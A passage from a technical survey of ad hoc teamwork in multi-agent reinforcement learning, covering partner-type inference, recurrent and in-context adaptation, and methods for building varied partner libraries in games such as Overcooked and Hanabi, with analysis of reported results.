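How much the mistake lowers the agent's score depends on the game. Suppose that in the weighted corner game type 1 goes to A in 80% of episodes and to B in the rest, and type 2 does the reverse. The real partner chooses A or B with equal probability, and the agent sees each choice afterwards. While the agent considers the two types equally likely, it goes to C or D and earns 6 points, the best possible score. But once the partner has gone to A one more time than to B, the agent gives type 1 a probability of 80%. It then goes to A, expecting 6.8 points, but earns only 5 on average. It returns to C or D only when the counts are tied,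 and the probability of a tie after 100 episodes is about 8%. In plain Cooperative Reaching, which gives no points for a mismatch, the same mistake would be harmless, because no response to this partner earns more than going to A or B.

Types that are wrong but close can work well. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in a larger foraging game with three players and eight food items. They gave HBA four hand-written types, such as "go to the closest food", which all assumed that players could see the whole grid. None of the real teammates matched a type. They either saw only part of the grid or were learning programs, and some changed their behaviour at random. HBA still finished 83% of the games, against 73 to 75% for three learning algorithms that used no types, and its payoff per step was more than double theirs. The learning teammates had come to behave much like two of the four types,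 which explains part of the success. Six human players finished every game, and the best of them earned more per step than a version of HBA that knew the true types, partly because people plan further ahead.

Albrecht and colleagues tried to determine exactly when an agent can complete a task even though its types are wrong. In one of their examples, the partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the players complete the task as soon as they both make the same move. The agent's two types are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the players complete the task by then at the latest. If the agent's only type is "right, left, right, left", it expects to match its partner every time but always makes the opposite move, so it never completes the task.

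They call a set of types *critical* if it can lead the agent into a trap like this one. The agent enters a group of states that it never leaves, it always has an action that it expects to lead to success, and success really is possible by some action. They then compare the agent with a fully informed one that always knows its partner's type:

| What the informed agent achieves | When an agent with wrong types achieves it too |
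|---|---|
| It has some chance of finishing | The types are not critical, and the agent takes only actions that could really lead to a finish |
| It is certain to finish | The types are not critical, and the agent enters only states that the informed agent might also enter next |
| It finishes with at least a given probability | The types are not critical, the agent takes only actions that the informed agent might take, and later rewards count in full |
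| It finishes by a given deadline with at least a given probability | States can be matched so that both agents move between matching states with the same probabilities |

Computer scientists call the last condition probabilistic bisimulation, and standard software can check it. However, the check requires the true types, which the agent does not have when it meets a stranger. The results also concern finishing the task, while most library training aims for a high return.

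### Testing whether a type is false

The agent cannot tell from the probabilities alone that every type is wrong, because they only measure how likely each type is relative to the others. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of each type separately. The agent scores how well the partner's actions fit the type, simulates the scores that a partner of that type would get, and rejects the type if a score like the actual partner's would be very unlikely.

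One of their scores divides the probability that the type gave to the observed action by the probability of the type's most likely action, then averages over time. In the left-right example, type 1 scores 1 for each left step and 0.25 for each right step. If the partner were type 1, the average would be about 0.85. A partner that steps left half the time averages 0.625. After 25 steps, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.06, so the gap of 0.225 is already hard to explain by chance. The same calculation is also evidence against type 2. The agent can therefore discover that both types are false even when Bayes' rule has probably made it almost certain of one of them. It could then try other types or switch to a cautious default policy.

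The test was run in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the hypothesis about the partner was false in half of them. The partners chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions at random, with probabilities that changed at every step. With a suitable score, the test's accuracy was close to 100%. A score based only on how often the partner took each action did poorly, because all the partners used every action about equally often in the long run.

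The test was less reliable with partners that react to the agent. It rarely rejected a true hypothesis, but it often failed to reject a false one, because a false type may differ from the real partner only in situations that the agent never brings about. Detection improved when the other player acted at random, which exposed more of the partner's behaviour. In a cooperative task, however, acting at random to test the partner more thoroughly usually reduces reward.

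### One policy with memory

In the implicit approach, the designer trains a single network on the whole library, and the agent uses no list of types during play. The network has a memory, usually because it is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. Designers often train such a network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. RL², a method from 2016, also keeps the memory across episodes, so the agent can use what it learned about a partner in one episode during the next.

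In principle, the implicit and explicit approaches lead to the same behaviour with partners from the library. Training for the highest average return over $K$ partners weights them equally, so a policy with perfect memory that maximises this average acts as HBA would with a prior of $1/K$ on each partner and unlimited planning. But training may stop well short of that policy, and a designer can't easily tell what a network's memory encodes about its partner or test whether that information is wrong.

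Two methods add an explicit model of the partner to the network. LIAM trains part of the network to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions from what the agent has seen, and the policy receives the resulting summary as an extra input. MeLIBA also learns a summary but treats it as uncertain, as in Bayesian inference, and trains the agent to adapt as its estimate of the partner changes.

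*JaxAHT* compares LIAM and MeLIBA with plain PPO. All three agents had the same kind of recurrent network, so plain PPO also had memory. Each agent trained for 30 million steps (60 million in the Overcooked layout Coordination Ring) with a library from Fictitious Co-Play and, separately, with one from CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to follow different conventions. The scores are normalised returns with held-out partners, averaged over five training runs.

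Plain PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA did about equally well on two foraging grids. In Mini Hanabi, a version with three colours and three ranks, LIAM and MeLIBA both did markedly worse than PPO. In Overcooked, however, MeLIBA was well ahead of the other two, and LIAM beat PPO in Cramped Room. *JaxAHT* reports MeLIBA's advantage with both libraries in its main text, but the summary beside the results mentions a benefit only with the more varied CoMeDi library.

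*JaxAHT* attributes this result to the way Overcooked divides work into roles. The agent should deliver dishes if its partner carries onions, and vice versa. The right response changes sharply with the partner, and an explicit summary of the partner's behaviour may make that change easier to learn. In the other games, a recurrent network may already pick up what it needs, in which case the extra training goal adds nothing and can interfere with learning to earn reward.

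This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of roles. Overcooked differs from the other two games in many other ways, and the comparison covers only two of its layouts. Hanabi also fits the explanation poorly, because the right response to a hint depends heavily on the partner's conventions. A direct test would use a single game and vary only how strictly it separates the roles.

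### Learning to adapt from records

Some researchers hope that a network can learn to adapt from records of other agents' learning. This approach, *in-context reinforcement learning*, has worked in single-player tasks. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a network on long records of agents improving from beginner to expert. The network learns to predict the next action in these records, so that it might reproduce the improvement during play. Another method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of earlier experience.

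*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests both in OvercookedV2, a version of the game in which players see only part of the kitchen and lose points for wrong deliveries. For each kitchen layout, the training data came from PPO agents learning to work with 80 partners that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The held-out partners followed hand-written rules. Each partner kept the same policy for 100 episodes, which should give the agent plenty of time to learn about it.

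| Average return | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar layouts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new layouts | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Returns hardly rose over the 100 episodes. Increasing the network's context from 250 steps (2.5 episodes) to 2,000 steps (20 episodes) brought no consistent gain. Larger networks helped slightly. Showing the network its partner's actions reduced the losses in one difficult layout and made little difference elsewhere. Replacing the network's main component with a recurrent one changed little.

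The averages leave little room to see adaptation in four of the six familiar layouts, though. In those four, the most capable partners earned 35 to 40 points even with the random baseline and 40 with the trained agents, while the least helpful partners scored zero with both trained agents. The other two layouts are more informative, but their results conflict. In one, the trained agents averaged 5.5 and 9.1, against 0.2 for the baseline. In the other, they did harm, averaging −7.9 and −15.9 against zero for the baseline.

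Both methods learn by imitation, but that may not be why they fail to adapt, since a third agent, trained on the same records to maximise return, did no better overall. It averaged 8.3 in familiar layouts and 3.4 in new ones. None of the three practised with the partners directly, as an agent does in ordinary library training, so their failure doesn't show that a recurrent agent trained through direct practice would also fail to adapt.

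### Choosing among specialists

Direct practice has its own weakness, because it tends to settle on one all-purpose policy. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, using a code that differs from one Alice to another. Bob either guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or passes for zero points. The number is then revealed.

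If the code gives each number a different signal, a Bob who doesn't know the code could earn about 13 points by passing the first time he sees a signal and remembering what it meant. He would need to do this for only three signals, since the fourth follows by elimination. This is far better than always passing, which only avoids the half point per round that guessing loses on average. Yet as the number of Alices in training grew, a single agent trained with all of them fell behind and drifted towards a fixed policy instead of learning to use the available information.

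The proposed remedy, choosing among specialists during play, starts by grouping the training partners. If training pairs $i$ and $j$ consist of policies $(\pi_i,\sigma_i)$ and $(\pi_j,\sigma_j)$, their similarity is

$$\frac{J(\pi_i,\sigma_j)+J(\pi_j,\sigma_i)}{J(\pi_i,\sigma_i)+J(\pi_j,\sigma_j)},$$

the return after swapping partners relative to the return before. Two pairs that both meet at landmark A have a similarity of 1, and a pair that meets at A has a similarity of 0 to one that meets at B. The groups thus depend on which partners work well with the same teammates, which brings them closer to groups with a shared best response than a comparison of movements would. A clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups, and the designer trains one specialist for each.

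The method chooses a specialist using networks that predict the partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. One network learns from all the partners, and each of the others learns from one group. During play, the agent follows the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to those of the general network. It starts with a random specialist because it has not yet seen the partner act.

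In tests with ten training partners and ten held-out partners, this agent matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven Overcooked layouts. When players could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven. In Counter Circuit, its lead grew as the library expanded from 5 to 75 partners. Removing either the grouping or the selection lowered the average return.

The evidence for this particular way of recognising partners is weaker. A rival method that selected its specialist by Bayes' rule more often chose the action the partner's original teammate would have taken, although it earned less on average. Predicting the partner's six basic moves instead of 44 detailed intentions worked nearly as well. The held-out partners came from the same training procedure as the library, with different random adjustments to their rewards, so these tests provide little evidence of how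 the agent would recognise a partner unlike any it had trained with.

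## Libraries built for varied behaviour

Designers can get varied partners by running one training program many times and relying on chance to make the partners differ. More deliberate methods use a language model to invent partners, reward partners for acting differently from one another, or give them private preferences. All of these methods vary what partners do, and designers hope that some of the differences also require a new response from the agent.

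### Separate runs and saved copies

Fictitious Co-Play relies mostly on chance to make its partners differ. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 partners by self-play in Overcooked, varying only the networks' random starting weights between runs. They kept three copies of each partner: the untrained network, the copy that had reached half of its final reward, and the finished one. The agent then trained with all 96 copies, whose policies stayed fixed, so it had to adapt to them.

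Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet in a passage. Copies saved early in each run add less skilled partners without extra training, because every partner passes through lower levels of skill anyway. An untrained partner contributes almost nothing, so the agent has to learn to cook and deliver soup alone.

The early copies mattered a great deal. The table gives soups delivered per episode, averaged over the five standard kitchens. "Varied networks" means the partners also differed in network size and whether they had memory.

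| Held-out partners | Full library | Without early copies | Varied networks | Varied networks, without early copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play partners | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained partners | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The last row is expected, since the full library contained untrained partners of the same kind. The first row is better evidence, because the library contained nothing fitted to human play. Removing the early copies also cut the library from 96 partners to 32, so some of the drop in score may come from its smaller size. But variety also matters, since varying the networks raised the score from 4.7 to 7.0 without adding partners.

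Chance is a less dependable source of conventions. *PopGen* includes a check on this in a game with four equally good landmarks. Across five libraries of four self-play partners each, the average library covered 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one library all four partners went west. *PopGen* describes this as a collapse, but it is about what independent random choices would produce:

$$4\left(1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^4\right)\approx 2.73.$$

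More runs solve this problem. With 32 partners choosing at random, the chance of missing any landmark is about 1 in 2,500.

More training runs don't help when training pushes every partner towards the same behaviour. In the same Overcooked experiments, fetching onions and putting them in pots made up 80% of the subtasks that the self-play partners completed, while serving soup rounded to 0%. An agent trained with these partners has little reason to load a pot itself, however many of them the library contains.

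### Bonuses for acting differently

*Maximum Entropy Population-based training* trains the partners together and pays them for spreading their actions out. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the average of the $K$ partners' action probabilities:

$$\bar\sigma(a\mid s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k(a\mid s).$$

Each partner plays with a copy of itself and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\bar\sigma(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],\qquad \mathcal{H}(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

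The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero when the average policy always picks the same action and highest when it picks all actions equally often. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to the game score. In practice, a partner that takes action $a$ receives an extra reward of $-\alpha\ln\bar\sigma(a\mid s)$, which is large if few partners would have done the same.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, started from a more obvious measure, which added each partner's own entropy to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of partners. That divergence becomes infinite if one partner never takes an action that another does, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the library's size. The entropy of the average policy avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues prove that it never exceeds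 the original measure, so increasing it raises a lower bound on that measure.

The entropy of the average policy is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\sigma)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\mathcal{H}(\sigma_k)}_{\text{randomness within partners}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\sigma_k\,\|\,\bar\sigma)}_{\text{differences between partners}}.$$

A choice between landmarks A and B shows why the split matters:

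| Library of two partners | Randomness within partners | Differences between partners | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One always chooses A, the other B | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Two partners that each always follow a different convention earn the same bonus as two that choose between the conventions by tossing a coin. The game score favours the first pair, because a partner that tosses a coin makes the same choice as its own copy only half the time. But if the bonus's weight, $\alpha$, is large, the bonus can outweigh the score. Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of their libraries for several values of $\alpha$. In Counter Circuit, it rose from 0.988 with no bonus to 1.791 with $\alpha=0.04$.

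Overcooked has six actions, so the maximum entropy is $\ln 6\approx1.792$. The default library had five partners, and five deterministic partners could reach at most $\ln5\approx1.609$. The total exceeded this, so some partners must have been acting partly at random. It was also so close to the maximum that the bonus had probably outweighed the reward for cooking. *PopGen*, which uses this method for comparison, sets $\alpha$ to 0.005 in Overcooked.

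*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) rewards only the second part, the differences between partners. This quantity is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it is zero for the two coin-tossers, so they receive no reward.

*TrajeDi*, short for trajectory diversity, compares whole sequences of actions. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train the agent $\pi$ and its partners at the same time by minimising

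$$\mathcal{L}=-\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi,\sigma_k)+J(\sigma_k,\sigma_k)\big)+J(\pi,\pi)+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K)\right].$$

The terms in $J$ ask the agent to do well with every partner, and every player to do well with its own copy. The last term is the bonus. For a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps,

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda=\frac1K\sum_k\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\sigma_k}\left[\frac1T\sum_t\ln\frac{\delta_{k,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}\right],\qquad \delta_{k,t}(\tau)=\prod_{t'}\sigma_k(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\lambda^{|t-t'|}},$$

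where $\bar\delta_t$ is the average of $\delta_{k,t}$ over the partners. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the comparison looks beyond the current step. With $\lambda=0$, only the action at step $t$ counts. With $\lambda=1$, the whole trajectory does.

Suppose two partners follow fixed ten-step routines that differ in one step. The distance between them is $\ln2\approx0.69$ when $\lambda=1$, the same as if they differed at every step, but a tenth of that when $\lambda=0$. Lupu and colleagues introduced the adjustment to stop nearly identical policies from earning the full bonus through trivial differences.

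TrajeDi was tested in a one-step game in which one player picks a row from 1 to 10 and the other picks a column. Column 1 scores one point with row 1 or row 2, column 2 scores nothing, and every other column scores one point with the row of the same number and at most 0.02 with any other row. Each library had two partners. The players observe nothing before choosing, so an agent can be a best response to two different partners only if one choice suits both. Only column 1 allows this, because one partner can favour row 1 and the other row 2. Agents from 50 separate TrajeDi libraries all found this solution and coordinated perfectly with one another. Agents trained with ordinary libraries of two did barely better than chance, and no better than agents trained alone.

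The two partners in such a library are superficially different in the sense of Rahman and colleagues, because a single response suits both. Having a single response helped in the test because the strangers came from the same procedure and had settled on the same column. A TrajeDi agent would score nothing with a stranger who always picks column 5. The bonus therefore solves zero-shot coordination in this game but doesn't help with ad hoc teamwork.

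The same kind of test in Hanabi also favoured the bonus. In the *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (2021), Lupu, Cui and colleagues report that players trained individually by Other-Play averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Best responses to a library of such players averaged almost the same, 23.66, while best responses to a library trained with the TrajeDi bonus averaged 24.09.

A third kind of bonus makes partners easy to tell apart by their behaviour. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) uses this bonus in a visually complex task where a robot and its partner rearrange objects. Earlier methods had failed to produce varied partners in this task. With the bonus, the agent's success rate with new partners in unfamiliar surroundings was 35% higher than with the comparison methods.

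### Partners with preferences of their own

The methods described so far train every partner to score well in the game, so their libraries tend to leave out partners with other preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues illustrate this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) with Distant Tomato, an Overcooked kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so the best strategy is to cook only onions, and every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play library did so. When a partner brought tomatoes instead, the agent added onions to the same pot and spoiled the soup.

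Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives each partner a private reward:

$$R_w(s,a)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

Here $\phi_j$ counts events of type $j$, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and $w_j$ is a random weight. One partner may be rewarded for using tomatoes, and another penalised for handling dishes. Each partner trains with a teammate that is rewarded with the ordinary score, until neither can gain much by changing its own policy alone. Only the partner is then kept in the library.

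Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy a person might follow is optimal under some private reward. A private reward of zero already meets this condition, because it makes a partner indifferent between all policies. The theorem therefore does not show that random weights on a short list of events will produce the partners an agent is likely to meet.

Partners trained with different reward weights often behave the same way. To remove near-duplicates, the method counts how often each event happens when a partner plays, then repeatedly adds the partner whose counts differ most from those of the partners already chosen. Of 36 partners trained with private rewards, it kept 18 and combined them with 18 from Maximum Entropy training. Keeping all 36 instead of 18 lowered the agent's scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Leaving out the Maximum Entropy partners lowered its scores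 in Counter Circuit.

The held-out partners in the next table followed hand-written scripts. All four methods used libraries of 36 partners, and each policy trained for 100 million steps.

| Kitchen and partner's habit | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy | TrajeDi | Hidden-Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato: the same, but also delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
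| Counter Circuit: leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages: cooks onions and delivers | 297.7 | 298.5 | 290.0 | 300.1 |

Training with partners that had private rewards made little difference to the agent's score with the partner that cooked onions and delivered soup, as an ordinary partner would. It raised the score more than tenfold with the partner that only put tomatoes in pots, which ordinary variety in the library had not prepared the agent for.

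Building a library by altering partners' rewards requires a designer to know the game well enough to list the events that partners might care about. In a cooking game, for example, a designer who leaves tomatoes off the list may never get a partner that cooks with them. Altered rewards have since become common, and the library in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses them. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a separate TrajeDi library under each of several altered rewards, then has the resulting agents vote on every action.

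### Blending partners into new ones

Training a partner takes a lot of computation, so some methods make new partners out of existing ones. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) averages the action probabilities of several library members with random weights. It draws new weights for each round of training, so the agent rarely trains with the same blend twice. Blending partners of similar skill gave more varied behaviour than blending across the whole library.

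The best response to a blend of partners can differ from the best response to any of the partners in it. Suppose two partners go to the same landmark, one walking round a counter to the left and the other to the right. The agent's best response is the same for both. A blend chooses between them again at every step, so it may move back and forth in front of the counter and never arrive. Becker and colleagues' theorem, that a mixture of partners with the same best response keeps that response, applies only when the partner picks one policy at the start and sticks to it. Blending may therefore add useful new partners to the library, but also confused ones that no real stranger resembles.

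Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, learn a model that can generate partners. Their method, GAMMA, starts with records of play, either by people or by an existing library. One network, the encoder $q$, compresses each record into a short list of numbers $z$ that describes the player's style. A second network, the decoder $p$, predicts the player's next action $a_t$ from $z$ and the play so far, $\tau_{<t}$. Training maximises

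$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(\cdot\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\ln p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\right].$$

The first term improves the predictions, and the second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution gives a usable style. In each training episode, the designer draws a new $z$ and the decoder plays as the partner, keeping that style throughout the episode, unlike a blend that chooses again at every step. With a few records of human play, the designer can also draw styles close to those of the people recorded.

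Liang and colleagues support their claim of wider coverage with a map of styles, on which the generated partners fill gaps between the original ones. Distance on the map measures difference in behaviour, and they note that partners who behave differently may still share a strategy. The model also depends on its records, so if everyone in them cooks onions, it is unlikely to generate a partner who cooks tomatoes. The method improved scores with people even when it and the comparison method started from the same library, so the generated partners were useful whether or not they filled every gap.

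### Partners invented by language models

*LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents *SemDiv*, a method that uses a language model to suggest kinds of partner, such as a tomato cook, that need not appear in any record of play. In each round, the language model describes a new way of cooperating and turns the description into a reward function, and reinforcement learning trains a partner on that reward. The method then checks that the partner is new, makes sense and matches the description. The agent learns a specialised policy for working with each partner, and when it meets an unknown one, a language model chooses among these policies. In four games with five held-out partners each, SemDiv produced behaviours that the competing methods never reached.

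A language model can also play the partner itself. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) searches automatically for prompts that make these partners behave in varied ways. Training against them is slow. In the *PopGen* tests, an episode took 110 seconds when a language model chose every action and about 10 seconds when the partner was an ordinary program.

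*PopGen* has language models write that program. In the first stage, a model receives a description of the game and proposes about twice as many behaviours as the designer needs, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot. The model also states how probable each proposal is, which encourages less obvious answers. In response to a second prompt, it merges duplicates and keeps the best proposals.

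The variety of the resulting list is the average distance between the descriptions:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k\cdot e_l)},$$

where $e_k$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of description $k$. A language model also grades each behaviour from 0 to 5 on whether a real player might act that way, whether it suits the game and whether it is specific. Over lists of 30 behaviours, *PopGen* reached a variety of 0.728 and a quality of 12.74 out of 15. Asking for each behaviour separately gave better quality (14.45) but much less variety (0.446). Compared with SemDiv's way of generating descriptions, *PopGen* gained 30% in variety and gave up 6% in quality.

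In the second stage, the language model writes a short Python program for each behaviour. The program plays several episodes with a fixed scripted teammate. A model that can read images uses screenshots and game records to judge whether each episode shows the intended behaviour. If too few do, another model, the advisor, diagnoses the problem and the language model revises the program, up to five times in the tests. In one foraging example, the program revised with the advisor's feedback no longer mixed up north and south, and it placed its player where both players could collect the food. Without the advisor, the revised program tried to collect food without checking that its teammate was nearby.

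This loop raised the share of episodes that showed the intended behaviour from 57% to 66%, measured on starting positions it had not used. Partners trained on rewards written by a language model, as in SemDiv, showed the intended behaviour in 43% of episodes overall and only 12.5% in foraging. Each of these partners took about 48 minutes to train, while a program took 8 seconds to write. In all four test games, agents trained with the programs scored higher than agents trained with the reward-based partners, even though both libraries started from the same descriptions.

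### PopGen's results with scripted strangers

The four games were a rendezvous at one of four landmarks (worth 2 points), Level-Based Foraging, a hunting game and a large Overcooked kitchen. In the hunting game, a player can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points, but catching a stag, worth 2 points, takes both players. Each game had four held-out partners that followed hand-written scripts, which the language models never saw. In Overcooked, for example, one partner only loaded pots and another only fetched dishes and served. The table gives the average score over the four partners and, in brackets, the average score with each agent's worst partner.

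| Library | Rendezvous | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 (1.41) | 0.87 (0.76) | 1.59 (1.33) | 120.9 (31.2) |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 (1.40) | 0.59 (0.49) | 1.02 (0.64) | 86.3 (11.2) |
| Maximum Entropy | 1.45 (0.62) | 0.72 (0.68) | 1.30 (0.98) | 33.8 (2.3) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 (0) | 0.80 (0.73) | 1.27 (1.07) | 40.5 (0) |
| Self-play | 1.01 (0) | 0.81 (0.71) | 1.21 (1.04) | 63.4 (0) |

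*PopGen* came first in every column, but its lead is convincing mainly in the hunting game. In the rendezvous, its worst-partner score was practically the same as CoMeDi's. In Overcooked, its worst-partner score averaged 31.2 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. A spread this large means that a few good runs raised the average while others scored close to zero with their worst partner.

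The average in Overcooked also obscures differences between partners. With a partner that loaded and started the pot but never served, the *PopGen* agent scored 341 and CoMeDi scored 81. With the two partners that served but never loaded the pot, CoMeDi scored 141 and 112, while *PopGen* scored 53 with each. *PopGen*'s higher average therefore came from one partner with whom high scores were easy.

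The *PopGen* agent did adapt its role to its partner, though. It served about eight soups per episode when the partner cooked, and it loaded about five onions when the partner served. The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents never loaded an onion for any held-out partner.

These were weak versions of the rival methods. The Fictitious Co-Play library had copies from four training runs instead of 32, and the Overcooked agents trained for 4 million steps, compared with 100 million in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The held-out partners may also have favoured *PopGen* because, much like the partners in its library, they were short programs that each followed a role describable in one sentence.

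Another experiment in Overcooked varied the number of different behaviours in the library from one to eight. The library always had eight places, with copies filling any spare ones, and each number of behaviours had five runs with newly generated partners. With one or two behaviours, every agent scored close to zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the average worst-partner score rose to as much as 39. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average score over all held-out partners by 34%, and adding more raised it only slightly.

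This is roughly what we would expect if the held-out partners called for a few broad roles. An agent that has trained only with cooks who load the pot has no reason to learn to load it, and a second behaviour added to the library may be just another way of loading. Each further behaviour makes it more likely that the library includes a partner who serves instead. But the variety of the descriptions also levelled off at about four behaviours, which could explain the result equally well.

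### Different movements, same response

The main objection to all these methods is that they may fill a library with partners that differ only superficially. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes this point about Overcooked, where cooks can take many routes to the same job, and a measure that compares actions or trajectories counts each route as new.

Such a measure can fail completely in the corner-meeting game. From the centre of a five-by-five grid, a partner has six shortest routes to each corner. One library could contain four partners that take different routes to corner A, and another could contain four partners that each go to a different corner. In both libraries no two trajectories coincide, so with $\lambda=1$ the TrajeDi bonus is $\ln4\approx1.39$, the highest possible for four partners. Every partner also gets the maximum score when paired with a copy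 of itself. But an agent trained with the first library learns to go to only one corner, while an agent trained with the second can learn to go to all four.

If anything, the rest of the TrajeDi objective favours the worse library, because an agent can do well with all four of that library's partners without finding out which one it has. Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because two routes to the same corner can differ at most of their steps.

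Describing partners in words can also make them seem different when they call for the same response from the agent. A cook who hoards onions on the counter sounds very different from one who wanders around the kitchen, but with either of them the agent probably has to make the soup by itself. Comparing event counts, as Hidden-Utility Self-Play does, has the same weakness.

Variety of movement is still useful. The argument for covering each response once assumes that an agent that has learned a response can carry it out with every partner who needs it, but a neural network may not manage this. A partner who takes an unfamiliar route can put the agent in a position it never saw in training, where it may act badly even though the right response hasn't changed. Lupu and colleagues give this as a reason for seeking varied partners. Training on four routes to corner A won't teach the agent about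 corner B, but it may make the agent much more reliable at reaching A.

Simple variety has also done well when the methods were trained on equal terms. Yu and colleagues retrained the older methods with as many steps and partners as their own, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and tested them with models fitted to human play. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, Fictitious Co-Play scored 283, twice the best result published until then, and Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 300. In Counter Circuit, Maximum Entropy training scored 109 and Hidden-Utility Self-Play 107. TrajeDi, which pursues differences between trajectories most directly, scored only 60 there. Some of the gaps in earlier comparisons therefore probably came from unequal training, not from differences between the libraries.

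But those test partners were easy for a library to cover. The kitchens had only onions, and Yu and colleagues found that the fitted models reproduced just a narrow part of how people play. In Distant Tomato, the same well-trained methods, with the same 36 partners each, scored less than a tenth of what was possible when paired with a cook that would use only tomatoes.

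## Libraries of partners that call for different responses

Two partners call for different responses if the teammate that suits one does badly with the other. A designer can check this by training a teammate for each partner, swapping the teammates, and measuring how much the game's score falls.

### The cross-play matrix

Suppose a library has $K$ partners, and each partner $\sigma_i$ trains with its own teammate $\pi_i$. The *cross-play matrix* records how every teammate does with every partner:

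$$C_{ij}=J(\pi_i,\sigma_j).$$

The diagonal entries of the matrix are self-play returns, and the rest are cross-play returns. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues look for a library of $K$ partners with high self-play returns and low cross-play returns. High self-play returns rule out partners with whom no teammate can score. Low cross-play returns mean that no teammate suits two partners, so an agent that trains with the whole library has to learn $K$ different responses.

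Their method, *BRDiv* (short for best-response diversity), trains the partners and teammates together to maximise

$$\sum_i C_{ii}+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\big[(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+(C_{ii}-C_{ji})\big].$$

The difference $C_{ii}-C_{ij}$ is what teammate $i$ loses when it plays with partner $j$ instead of partner $i$. The difference $C_{ii}-C_{ji}$ is what partner $i$ loses when it plays with teammate $j$ instead of teammate $i$. The weight $\alpha$, which was fixed at 1 in the original version, sets how much these losses count.

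Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, propose a similar method called *LIPO*. Each pair in the library maximises its own objective,

$$C_{ii}-\lambda\max_{j\neq i}X_{ij},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the return when pairs $i$ and $j$ swap members, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Only the most compatible other pair counts against pair $i$.

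LIPO can also vary how each pair moves. It gives each player a random number and rewards behaviour that reveals the number, so the players learn several ways to carry out the same convention. In a game with four landmarks, a library of four pairs found every landmark even without the random numbers, but adding them made the routes more varied.

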